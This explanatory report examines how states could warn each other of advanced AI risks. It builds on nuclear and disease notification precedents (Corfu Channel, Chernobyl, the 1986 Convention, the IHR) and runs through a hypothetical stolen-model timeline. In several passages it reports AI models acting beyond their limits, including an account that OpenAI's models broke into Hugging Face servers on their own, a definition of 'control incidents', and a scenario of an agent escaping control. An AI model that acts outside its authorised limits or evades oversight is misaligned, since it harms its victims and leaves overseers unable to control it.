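# How states could warn each other of advanced AI risks through international bodies

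## What it means for one state to notify others of a risk

International risk notification means one government telling others, directly or through an international body, that a specific danger has arisen and may affect them. States accepted a duty to do this for nuclear accidents in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations contain a similar duty for disease outbreaks. As of December 2026, no treaty of comparable reach covers advanced artificial intelligence, though some governments have begun to promise each other something similar. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that signatories to a declaration led by France in November 2026 voluntarily committed to "early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI. The declaration's stated reason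 is that "frontier models", the most capable AI models of their day, "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact".

### Sharing, reporting, response and assessment

Several other activities carry information about AI dangers, and people often use their names interchangeably. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, lists three of these activities separately in its title. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

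Information sharing is continuous and needs no triggering event, and every participant both gives and receives information. The Forum's members have shared information under a voluntary agreement since March 2025. They exchange details of flaws in their models (such as a prompt that defeats the safeguards), threats against the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

In incident reporting, a company tells its own government or regulator about an event that has met set criteria, usually because a law requires it to, and the information flows one way. The Forum's definition calls such a report a "formal notification", which can cause confusion because reporting and notification differ in who informs whom. A company reports to an authority that can often fine it for failing to do so, while a government notifies other governments as equals and hardly anyone can punish it for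 staying silent.

Incident response means containing the damage from an incident and recovering from it. The company's own engineers, lawyers and security staff do most of this work, with outside help in serious cases. The Forum warns against assuming that a duty to report creates the capacity to respond. The same warning applies between states, since a ministry can receive a good warning and have nobody to act on it.

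Confusing these activities does practical harm, because companies will say less in a sharing forum if a remark there can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members are the companies that such duties would bind, so they have an interest in the narrow reporting rules the brief argues for, but the distinctions still hold.

A fourth activity, scientific assessment, is much slower. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that governments need a common scientific picture of the risks if they are to act together. The best-known attempt to provide one is the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, used evidence from before December 2025 and stated that nobody had yet reported a cyberattack that was fully autonomous from start to finish.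 In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). The report was not mistaken, because it summarized a year's worth of knowledge rather than alerting states to a single current event, as a notification does.

Attempts to measure how ready countries are tend to group notification with other kinds of cooperation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises under a single heading. Its indicators include whether a country's computer emergency team belongs to an international or regional network, and whether the country has joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. Both are useful, but a country could score well on them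 and still withhold a warning that would embarrass it.

### The parts of a notification system

Any arrangement for warning other states, whatever the danger, has to settle the same handful of matters.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that, once met, calls for a notification |
| Sender | Who may decide that the state will speak, and on what authority |
| Contact point | The named office in each state that sends and receives messages, usually at any hour |
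| Content | The facts that a message must include |
| Deadline | How soon the first message must leave, and when updates follow |
| Confidentiality | Who may read the message, and what they may use it for |
| Verification | How recipients or an international body can check the facts |
| Follow-up | What recipients do once they know |

The most important part of a notification rule is what triggers the duty to notify. The rule can let a government judge whether an event is serious enough, or it can list events that the government must report at once, even if no one has confirmed harm. A list makes it harder for officials to justify waiting, but it also leads to some false alarms.

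Near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are harder to classify. The Frontier Model Forum would leave many of them to voluntary sharing, since too many minor reports can bury the important ones. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review, calls instead for structured records of near misses that countries can compare. Each record would give the AI system's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the steps that contained it and the effects. These positions seem compatible, because records meant for comparison do not need to arrive as quickly as urgent warnings. Governments could exchange most near-miss records more slowly and keep the urgent channel clear.

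The Forum points out that a deadline that assumes a finished investigation will produce unreliable reports. A system can avoid this by asking for a short first message with whatever facts the sender has, and corrections later. As for confidentiality, the Forum's members may use what they learn from one another only for listed safety and security purposes. Governments could accept similar limits, but it would be very hard to check what an intelligence service did with a warning.

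### A stolen model, day by day

Suppose thieves copy the weights of the best model made by a frontier developer in state A. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. What the thieves do next could harm both state B and state C. The dates that follow are invented.

The thieves finish copying the file on day 0. The company notices odd network traffic on day 6 and concludes on day 10 that the whole file was copied, but no government knows about the theft yet.

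The company must now tell state A if the law requires it to. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a November 2026 commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, observes that no US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, so governments may have little information to share with each other. Some US states have filled part of the gap. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that California's law covers the theft of model weights. Where no law requires a report, a company may wait for its lawyers' advice or for a time when the news would hurt its share price less. Suppose this company reports on day 13.

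When a developer reports that a model's weights have been stolen, the report goes to a domestic regulator. Someone there has to recognise that the theft concerns other countries and pass the report to the contact point. If the trigger for notifying other states is confirmed harm, the report goes no further, because nobody has yet been harmed. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, regard this as a design fault. The developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do afterwards, and the harm may be irreversible by the time anyone confirms it. They would make the theft of a sufficiently dangerous model's weights an immediate trigger.

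Even with theft on an always-notify list, officials in A may hesitate, perhaps because they suspect B of the theft. Similar suspicions are fairly common between real governments. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the charge groundless. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported the dispute and also that the two governments were discussing how to warn each other of AI incidents. In the imagined case, A's police also want the theft kept quiet while they trace the thieves, and its intelligence service fears that a precise message would reveal its sources. On day 18, A sends a full message to C and nothing to B.

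C needs to know which model was stolen, what it can do once someone removes its safeguards, when it was stolen, and what signs would indicate its use. If A reported only a "significant AI security event", it could comply with a badly drafted rule without helping anyone. But every useful detail also helps readers judge what the stolen file is worth, which gives A's officials another reason to leave details out.

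The message reaches State C on a Friday evening, but the small cyber team that monitors the inbox doesn't open it until Monday. If C has prepared for such warnings, the team can alert hospitals and power companies, speed up security updates, and ask synthetic DNA makers to screen orders more strictly. Otherwise, someone files the message and nobody acts on it.

B learns of the theft from a newspaper on day 20. B can ask A about it directly, or an international body can send A a verification request, which asks a state about an event the body learned of from another source. A may confirm the theft, deny it or ignore the question. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, ignoring it has very few consequences for A.

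By then the thieves have had a working model for almost three weeks. In this invented example, the government of A held the information for only five of the eighteen days before it sent its first message. Quicker diplomacy would have saved some of that time, but earlier detection and a firm requirement for the company to report could have saved more.

### Dangers that cross borders

Stolen model weights cross borders easily because they are stored as files. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it. The same is true of stolen weights. The theft harms the company immediately, but other countries have to worry about what the thief can then do with the model.

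One possible risk is that AI could help people build biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on biological and chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Controlled studies suggest that AI gives substantially more help than the internet alone, though Bengio and colleagues want larger studies. It also remains unclear how much the practical obstacles to obtaining a weapon still hold people back. The attacker, the company whose model the attacker uses and the intended victims may be in three different countries, and a pathogen, once released, can infect people in many more.

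Cyberattacks cross borders because much of the world runs the same software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in a program can exploit it wherever people run that program. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real programs. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion.

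Loss of control can happen without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for extreme cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Experts disagree sharply about how likely that is. For warning other states, it is more useful to define the term more broadly, as an AI system acting outside the control of those responsible for it, even briefly. Three US agencies adopted a similar definition in October 2026, according to Eurasia Review. They define a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. An agent with an internet connection can reach servers in other countries as easily as domestic ones.

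Gomez and colleagues propose a sensible general test: international action is warranted only where a purely national response would fall short because the harm, the means of responding or control over the spread lies in several countries. Many AI failures do not meet this test, such as a faulty rostering system in one hospital, which is a matter for the authorities there.

### What a warning is meant to add

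The most obvious benefit of a warning is time to prepare. In the stolen-weights case, a week's notice would let C protect its hospitals before an attack. Some measures can also be taken only by the state that receives the warning. If the thieves run the model in a data centre in B, only B's police can enter the building, and A's decision not to warn B could prevent them from acting.

Governments also learn from each other's accidents. A safeguard that failed in one company's model may well fail in similar models elsewhere, and Gomez and colleagues would alert other developers for that reason alone. But a notification system that only forwarded company reports would miss some incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite a disinformation campaign with links to Russian military intelligence that left no signal in any AI developer's systems; intelligence services, journalists and media auditors detected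 it.

A state may also mistake an accident for an attack. Mehr News Agency's *جهان برای «چرنوبیل هوش مصنوعی» آماده است؟* ("Is the world ready for an 'AI Chernobyl'?") summarises a *Foreign Policy* essay that gives an example. An AI agent running in a data centre in the Gulf breaks into a French company. The company sees only a powerful intrusion from someone else's infrastructure, and the French government has very little time to decide whether it faces a crime, an AI test that has got out of control or a foreign intelligence operation. A wrong guess could lead to sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack.

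The Hugging Face intrusion resembled this on a small scale. The company suspected an AI developer because the attack was so sophisticated, and OpenAI confirmed the suspicion the following week, the Associated Press reported. The two companies then worked on the problem together. Rival governments cannot count on such cooperation, so the system that American and Chinese officials discussed in September 2026 could include telling the other side when an autonomous system had done something that looked like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. But a state that had attacked on purpose could send the same message. The recipient has reason to believe it only if it can check the facts or if earlier warnings from the same office turned out to be true.

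## The duty to warn of nuclear accidents, before and after Chernobyl

International law contained a duty to warn other states long before any treaty on nuclear accidents. On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. Britain and Albania took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Its judgment, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), is still the usual starting point for arguments about a duty to warn.

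The judges never established who had laid the mines, and they found no proof that Albania had laid them or helped anyone else to. They still held Albania responsible, because its authorities must have known about the minefield and had kept quiet. A lookout reported the ships at about one in the afternoon, almost two hours before the first explosion, which left ample time to warn them. No peacetime treaty required a warning. The judges relied on "elementary considerations of humanity", freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts against other states' rights.

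They also took into account what Albania could realistically have done. If someone had laid the mines only the night before, a general notice to the world's shipping might have been impossible, but officials on the coast could still have warned ships approaching the minefield. The same reasoning would apply to an AI incident in which a government knows whose network is under attack but not yet how far the danger extends.

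Britain's main difficulty was proving that Albania knew about the mines. The Court refused to presume knowledge just because Albania controlled the waters. But outsiders can rarely gather proof inside another state, so the Court accepted circumstantial evidence that left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania watched the channel closely, and the nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore. The Court's experts took a blacked-out motor ship past a lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it clearly.

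No such simple test exists for a data centre, because a dangerous program can't be told apart from any other from outside the building. Governments also have an incentive not to make AI developers report incidents, since knowing about an incident may give them a duty to warn, and without that knowledge they can plead ignorance. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how states have handled this problem for cyber operations. In 2021 a UN expert group expected states to act once they were aware of wrongful activity or had been told of it in good faith, but did not expect them to monitor everything on their networks. The Netherlands regards such diligence as a binding legal obligation, but Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have questioned or rejected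 that view.

### Harm through "physical consequences"

The Corfu judgment set out a principle but very little procedure. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law, filled in much of the detail in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in other countries. Under Article 8, a government that finds such a risk in a proposed activity must notify the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their response before authorising the activity. Article 17 requires a state to report emergencies without delay and by the fastest means it has. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, provided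 that it still cooperates in good faith.

These articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them, and the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no convention based on them. They carry most weight where they restate existing obligations, and the commentary on Article 8 cites the Corfu judgment to show that the article does so.

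Parts of the text would suit AI quite well. The articles apply to the activities of both private companies and the state, and they cover activities with a low probability of causing disastrous harm. The Commission declined to attach a list of dangerous activities, partly because changing technology would soon make it out of date. An always-notify list for AI could have the same problem, though states could avoid much of it by revising the list regularly.

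The obstacle is Article 1, which limits the articles to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". The Commission wanted mainly to exclude the effects of monetary and economic policy, but its commentary also says that the activity must have a physical quality and that the harm must flow from that quality. For example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in a war.

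An AI-run laboratory that let a pathogen escape would fall within this definition. The theft of model weights probably would not, because the later harm depends on what the thieves choose to do, as with weapons that someone decides to fire. An AI agent that escapes its operators' control and shuts down a foreign power grid is much harder to classify, because the damage would be physical but the activity that caused it was running software. Some lawyers argue that harm in the victim's territory should be enough, however it arrives. That is a reasonable view of the general principle against harming other states, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's commentary.

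The same duty may have other legal bases. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the human right to life that states must address threats to people abroad from AI development on their territory. This avoids the physical limit, but a duty to "address" a threat does not specify whom to warn or how soon. The Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, and UNIDIR notes that this work may extend to digital technology. For now, a government that stayed silent about a purely digital AI incident would have respectable legal arguments for doing so.

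### The first 68 hours at Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on Saturday, 26 April 1986. Plant managers told Moscow within hours but understated the damage. A government commission reached the neighbouring city of Pripyat that evening and soon learned how bad it was. At 2 p.m. on Sunday, buses began to evacuate the city's nearly 50,000 residents. By then the wind was carrying radioactive material north-west towards Scandinavia, but the Soviet government had still not warned anybody abroad.

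A Finnish station registered a rise in radiation on Sunday evening, but the public did not hear of it until the next day. At about seven on Monday morning, Swedish time, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant, some 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Managers suspected a leak at Forsmark and evacuated several hundred staff. Then other Swedish stations reported similar readings, which made a leak at Forsmark unlikely. Scientists identified a mixture of isotopes typical of a reactor rather than a bomb, and weather data showed that the air had come from the Soviet Union.

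That day, Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked Soviet agencies whether there had been an accident, and the agencies denied it. At about 9 p.m. Moscow time, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Soviet television read a statement of a few sentences. It acknowledged an accident at Chernobyl and damage to a reactor, but did not include the time of the accident or any radiation figures.

The Soviet silence delayed Poland's response. The thyroid gland absorbs radioactive iodine, and a dose of ordinary iodine can block this, but it works best if taken shortly before exposure or within a few hours afterward. Polish scientists detected the fallout on Monday morning, and the authorities began handing out iodine on Tuesday evening, more than three days after the explosion. Nauman and Wolff, who reviewed the campaign in 1993, counted 10.5 million doses for children. The improvised campaign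 was impressive, but if Moscow had called on Saturday, Polish officials could have had the iodine ready before the cloud arrived.

By the standard set in the Corfu Channel case, Soviet officials knew enough and had enough time to warn their neighbours, but no state sued. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear organisation in Vienna, had issued guidelines on exchanging information about radioactive releases in January 1985, but governments were free to ignore them. On 14 May 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international warning system. Negotiators had the guidelines to build on and finished a draft treaty by mid-August.

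### What the 1986 Convention requires

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It entered into force a month later because it needed the consent of only three states. Its provisions, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), settle most of the matters that any notification system must address.

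| Part | Rule in the Convention |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident with an actual or likely radioactive release that may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state |
| Sender | The state with jurisdiction or control over the facility or activity |
| Contact point | Named offices in each state and at the IAEA, available continuously |
| Content | First the nature, time and place; then the cause, the release, weather, measurements and protective measures, as far as the sender knows them |
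| Deadline | "Forthwith" for the first message and "promptly" for the details |
| Confidentiality | Recipients may use the details freely unless the sender gave them in confidence |
| Verification | None |
| Follow-up | Updates at suitable intervals, and prompt answers to affected states where reasonably practicable |

Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must warn others when a radioactive release is likely and may affect a neighbour, even if no harm has been confirmed. It need only supply the facts it has. But the convention sets no radiation level above which notification is compulsory, so the government of the country where the accident happened decides whether the release could be "of radiological safety significance" to others. The duty does not cover a reactor that comes close to disaster without a likely release.

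The state can notify its neighbours directly or through the IAEA, but it must tell the IAEA either way. The IAEA then informs the other parties, its own members and any other state that the accident may affect. A government that has broken off relations with its neighbour can therefore still warn it through the IAEA. Parties may also make bilateral arrangements, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for military matters with their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

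The convention covers a wide range of civilian activities, including reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, transport, and radioactive sources in medicine and industry. It also covers naval reactors, because it applies to reactors wherever they are located. It does not list nuclear weapons, but Article 3 says that states "may" notify others of accidents outside the list, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared in 1986 that they would do so for accidents involving weapons. A voluntary promise was probably the most that negotiators could get, and AI negotiators should expect the same resistance over military systems.

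The Convention contains no fines, sanctions or inspections. If two parties disagree about its application, they must consult for up to a year, after which either can take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. A state can refuse to be bound by either procedure when it joins. The IAEA list of reservations shows that the Byelorussian Soviet republic, which received much of Chernobyl's fallout, provisionally accepted the duty to notify from the day it signed but rejected compulsory dispute settlement. Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Uzbekistan also rejected it when joining in 2025.

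The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency. Its weak enforcement has probably helped it attract members. People who design AI agreements also treat it as a precedent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026), for instance, cites it alongside the treaties on civil aviation and safety at sea.

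### How the IAEA passes on a warning

The Convention left most of the practical arrangements to the IAEA. Its Incident and Emergency Centre, set up in Vienna in 2005, can respond at any hour. Each state names a warning point that can receive alerts day or night, and the authorities responsible for sending, confirming and answering messages. Officials file reports on a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies, where their counterparts in other countries can read them. The IAEA confirms an alert with the reporting state, passes it on and offers help.

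Countries use a separate scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, to tell the public how serious an event is. It runs from 1 to 7, and each step represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. The country where the event happened assigns the rating, often before it knows all the facts. Japan first rated the accident at Fukushima Daiichi at 4 and raised it to 7 a month later. The scale is useful for explaining events, but because ratings can change this much, it would be a poor trigger for urgent warnings, and the Convention does not use it as one.

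The IAEA also tests the system through exercises called ConvEx. The simplest check whether the contact points answer. The largest, held every few years, simulate a severe accident. More than 70 countries took part in one in June 2025, based on Romania's Cernavodă plant. The drills are useful because small errors matter. When Slovenia reported a coolant leak at its Krško plant in 2008, it mistakenly sent Austria a form marked as an exercise. The leak turned out to be harmless to the public, but the mistake annoyed Austrian officials.

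### Fukushima, ruthenium and war

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Japanese officials informed the IAEA of the emergency the same day. Nobody could have hidden this accident, but other governments were still disappointed with the information they received. The IAEA mostly relayed what Japan told it, while many states also wanted an independent judgement of how the accident might develop. Later that year, the IAEA's members gave it a larger role in analysis.

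On 4 April the plant's operator began releasing more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea to make room for water that was far more radioactive. South Korea objected that it had received no proper advance notice, and the Japanese government later admitted that its communication had fallen short. A state can evidently handle the first alert well and still fail to give its neighbours proper notice of a risky decision three weeks later.

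The ruthenium episode of 2017 was a harder test because no one admitted responsibility. In early October, laboratories across Europe began to detect ruthenium-106, a radioactive fission product, in the air. The IAEA asked European states for their measurements and whether they knew of any event that could explain them, but no state reported one. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, denied that its facilities were the source, although Russia's own weather service had measured very high levels near the Mayak nuclear complex in the southern Urals. Russian officials suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere.

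Masson and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, assembled about 1,300 measurements of air and fallout. Concentrations ranged from less than a millionth of a becquerel (one radioactive decay per second) per cubic metre to more than 0.15 becquerels, with the highest readings in Romania. They used the pattern of readings and the movement of the air to trace the release to the southern Urals. The ratio of two ruthenium isotopes suggested fuel that had left a reactor only about two years earlier, and the near absence of other radioactive elements pointed to an accident late in the reprocessing of spent fuel. These findings ruled out a satellite as the source of the release, which the team estimated at about 250 trillion becquerels in total.

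This is strong evidence about the source, but it does not prove that Russia broke the Convention. The levels in the rest of Europe were harmless, so Russia could have admitted the release and still argued that it had no "radiological safety significance" for another state. The duty to notify therefore had a gap where other governments most wanted an explanation. A duty to report AI incidents only when they cause significant harm abroad would likewise miss dangerous failures that happened to do little damage there, even though other countries might need to know about them.

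Recent wars show that governments will keep reporting nuclear incidents to the IAEA when they are attacked, partly because the victim of an attack has good reason to publicise it. Ukraine informed the IAEA when Russian forces seized the Chernobyl site in February 2022 and when fighting caused a fire at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant the following month. It did so again in February 2025, when a drone damaged the shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor. Iran told the IAEA about radiation levels after attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025. None of these attacks caused a release that endangered another country, so they did not test the full duty to warn.

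If Zaporizhzhia released radiation across a border, it would be unclear which state had to notify others. The plant is Ukrainian, but Russia controls it. The Convention applies to facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", which arguably puts the duty on both. The International Law Commission takes a similar view of occupation in its 2001 commentary, where a state that actually controls territory can have obligations even without lawful title to it. It is also debatable whether a deliberate attack counts as an "accident", though neighbouring states would need the warning either way.

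It is hard to say whether any state has ever formally invoked the Convention, because the duty to warn arises automatically once an accident meets the trigger, and an ordinary message can satisfy it. Japan's reports in 2011 are the most obvious candidate, since they concerned a large release and went through the channels that the Convention had created. But a state can send the same facts as routine information without conceding that the trigger was met. No international court has ruled on a breach. The Convention's clearest success is that governments now expect to report accidents and have somewhere to do it. There is much less evidence that the legal duty has made a reluctant government report an accident.

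### Why silence about radiation is costly

Other countries can put pressure on a government that is reluctant to report an accident by measuring the radioactivity themselves. Radioactive particles drift across borders, and sensitive instruments can detect them at levels far too low to hurt anyone. The mix of isotopes reveals what kind of facility they came from, and weather records narrow down its location. Any country with an air filter and a laboratory can collect this evidence without the reluctant government's permission. After Fukushima, stations built to detect nuclear tests tracked the radioactivity around the northern hemisphere within about two weeks.

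A government that stays silent about a large release should therefore expect others to find out, often within days, and to stop believing its later statements. If it admits the release early, it can at least explain what happened. Article 8 of the 1986 Convention allows a party with no nuclear activities to ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system for it if it borders a state that has a nuclear programme but is outside the Convention.

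Monitoring by other states makes an accident harder to deny, but only the state where it happens can give the earliest warning. Sweden learned of Chernobyl more than two days after the accident, and could not tell from its instruments how the reactor was behaving or how much more radiation it might release. In 2017, measurements pointed to a probable source in Russia, but Russia continued to deny it and faced no formal penalty.

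AI has nothing quite like this. Copying model weights releases nothing into the air, and the copy looks the same as the original. A dangerous result inside a company's test environment may leave no trace outside the building. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a common objection to nuclear-style oversight of AI, which is that diffuse and rapidly changing software is far harder to monitor than nuclear material. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what its computers are doing.

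The nearest equivalent to radioactive fallout is the evidence left when an AI system acts on somebody else's computers. The victims have logs, and security companies can compare the methods used in several attacks. The intrusion at Hugging Face left enough evidence for the company to suspect an AI developer. But such evidence usually exists only after an attack has begun. Unlike the isotopes in a cloud of ruthenium, it can also be disguised, because an attacker can route the attack through servers in several countries or plant false clues.

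Governments could narrow the gap by pooling logs from attacks and protecting employees who report concealed incidents. They could also help countries without large AI companies build their own forensic teams, much as Article 8 offers help with radiation monitoring. These measures would not reliably expose a theft that the thieves had not yet exploited.

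## Disease outbreak notification, from SARS to the revisions after COVID-19

Governments first met in 1851 to coordinate their defences against epidemics, because of cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes how those talks led to a bargain in which each state would tell the others about outbreaks, and the others would avoid health measures that harmed trade needlessly. The World Health Organization (WHO) put this bargain into binding regulations in 1951 and renamed them the International Health Regulations in 1969.

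The early regulations covered only a few named diseases, and from 1981 only cholera, plague and yellow fever. A government that found a case had 24 hours to tell WHO. It had no duty to report new diseases, so AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981, never came under the rules.

Even for the listed diseases, governments frequently failed to report outbreaks and routinely imposed excessive restrictions on countries that had them, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned its food. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, put the loss in food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in illness and lost work. WHO had no power to punish the neighbours for their bans, or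 to punish Peru if it had not reported the outbreak.

### SARS and the new regulations

In November 2002, health officials in Guangdong, in southern China, told the ministry in Beijing about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. Malani and Laxminarayan report that China did not tell WHO until early February 2003 and kept WHO teams out of Guangdong until April. The disease was severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a previously unknown coronavirus. In late February, a doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, some of whom carried the virus abroad. More than 8,000 people fell ill, and 774 died.

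By the night of the doctor's stay, WHO had known of the outbreak for about two weeks but still lacked details that hospitals elsewhere needed, such as the cause of the disease and how easily it spread. Chinese scientists had found evidence of a new coronavirus that same month, but WHO's scientists could not establish its link to the disease for themselves until mid-April. The late first message was therefore only part of the failure, and a rule requiring only a prompt first message would not have fixed the rest.

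China had not broken any rules, because SARS was not on the list. Its government feared for the economy, with some reason. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, which also cites an estimate that the outbreak cost the world economy $40 billion.

WHO had been trying to replace the old regulations since the 1990s, and SARS made that effort more urgent, as *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia* explains. WHO's members adopted the new International Health Regulations in May 2005, and the regulations took effect on 15 June 2007. They came to bind 196 states. Membership is nearly universal in large part because each new version binds every state that does not reject it by a deadline, whereas a treaty would need each government to ratify it.

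### How a report travels

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* require each state to name a National IHR Focal Point, usually in a health ministry or public health institute, as its contact point for outbreaks.

Local health workers report upwards, and national officials should be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, using Annex 2 of the regulations, a one-page flow chart. If an event qualifies, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The two periods together come to about three days, so *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* describes the rule as notification within 72 hours of detection. Neither period begins until someone has detected the outbreak.

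Annex 2 has an always-notify list of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A single case of any of them is enough, and some proposed criteria for AI incidents borrow the idea. For a second group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through four questions. They must do the same for any other event of possible international concern, even when its cause is unknown:

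1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to at least two of the questions. The fourth question treats the likelihood that other countries will overreact as a reason to tell WHO, because WHO may be able to calm them down if it hears early. But this also means officials are asked to report in exactly the cases where a report could hurt their country most.

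Because the questions do not name diseases, they cover a wide range of events. By December 2011, WHO's secure website for focal points listed 24 events reported by the United States. Half involved influenza, but the others included contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill. If an event falls within the IAEA's field, WHO must immediately forward the notification to the agency.

After first notifying WHO of an event, the state must keep sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of its control measures. A government that is unsure whether an event requires notification can instead consult WHO privately.

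WHO also no longer has to wait for the government to report an outbreak. It can use reports from doctors, journalists, aid groups or other states, but must ask the country concerned to verify them before acting on them. The country has 24 hours to reply, or at least acknowledge the request, and to send whatever information it has. If it turns down WHO's offer to assess the event together, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough. The 1986 nuclear convention has no such procedure. Even with these powers, WHO still depends on the government for access to patients and samples.

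WHO may not make a state's notification generally available to other states until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread or evidence that control measures are likely to fail. It then sends other governments, in confidence, the information they need to respond. These confidentiality rules make it less risky for a state to notify WHO early, but they cause some delay in warning other states.

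The system's highest alert is the public health emergency of international concern, an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. WHO's director-general decides whether to declare one after hearing from the affected state and a committee of outside experts, and the state cannot veto the decision. A declaration lets WHO issue temporary recommendations, which are not binding, but a country whose measures go beyond them and significantly disrupt international traffic must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO declared eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024, and most notified events fall far short of that level.

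### The *Hondius* through Annex 2

The cruise ship MV *Hondius* left Ushuaia in Argentina on 1 April 2026, and a passenger died on 11 April. Homeland Security Newswire's *Hantavirus at Sea* (2026) reports that some worried passengers left the ship at Saint Helena, a British island in the South Atlantic, and travelled on to a dozen countries before anyone had formally notified WHO. The British focal point did so on 2 May. The cause was the Andes virus, a hantavirus that people usually catch from rodents but can occasionally pass to each other.

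Hantavirus is not on the always-notify list, and at first nobody knew the disease was hantavirus, so the decision whether to notify depended on the four questions. The answers below are reconstructed from published facts and are not a record of what British officials concluded.

| Question | 12 April | Early May |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Unclear: one death | Yes: seven cases and three deaths among about 150 people |
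| Unusual or unexpected? | Unclear: one unexplained death at sea | Yes: a cluster of severe respiratory illness |
| Risk of international spread? | Unclear: passengers of many nationalities, but no sign of contagion | Yes: passengers had already dispersed |
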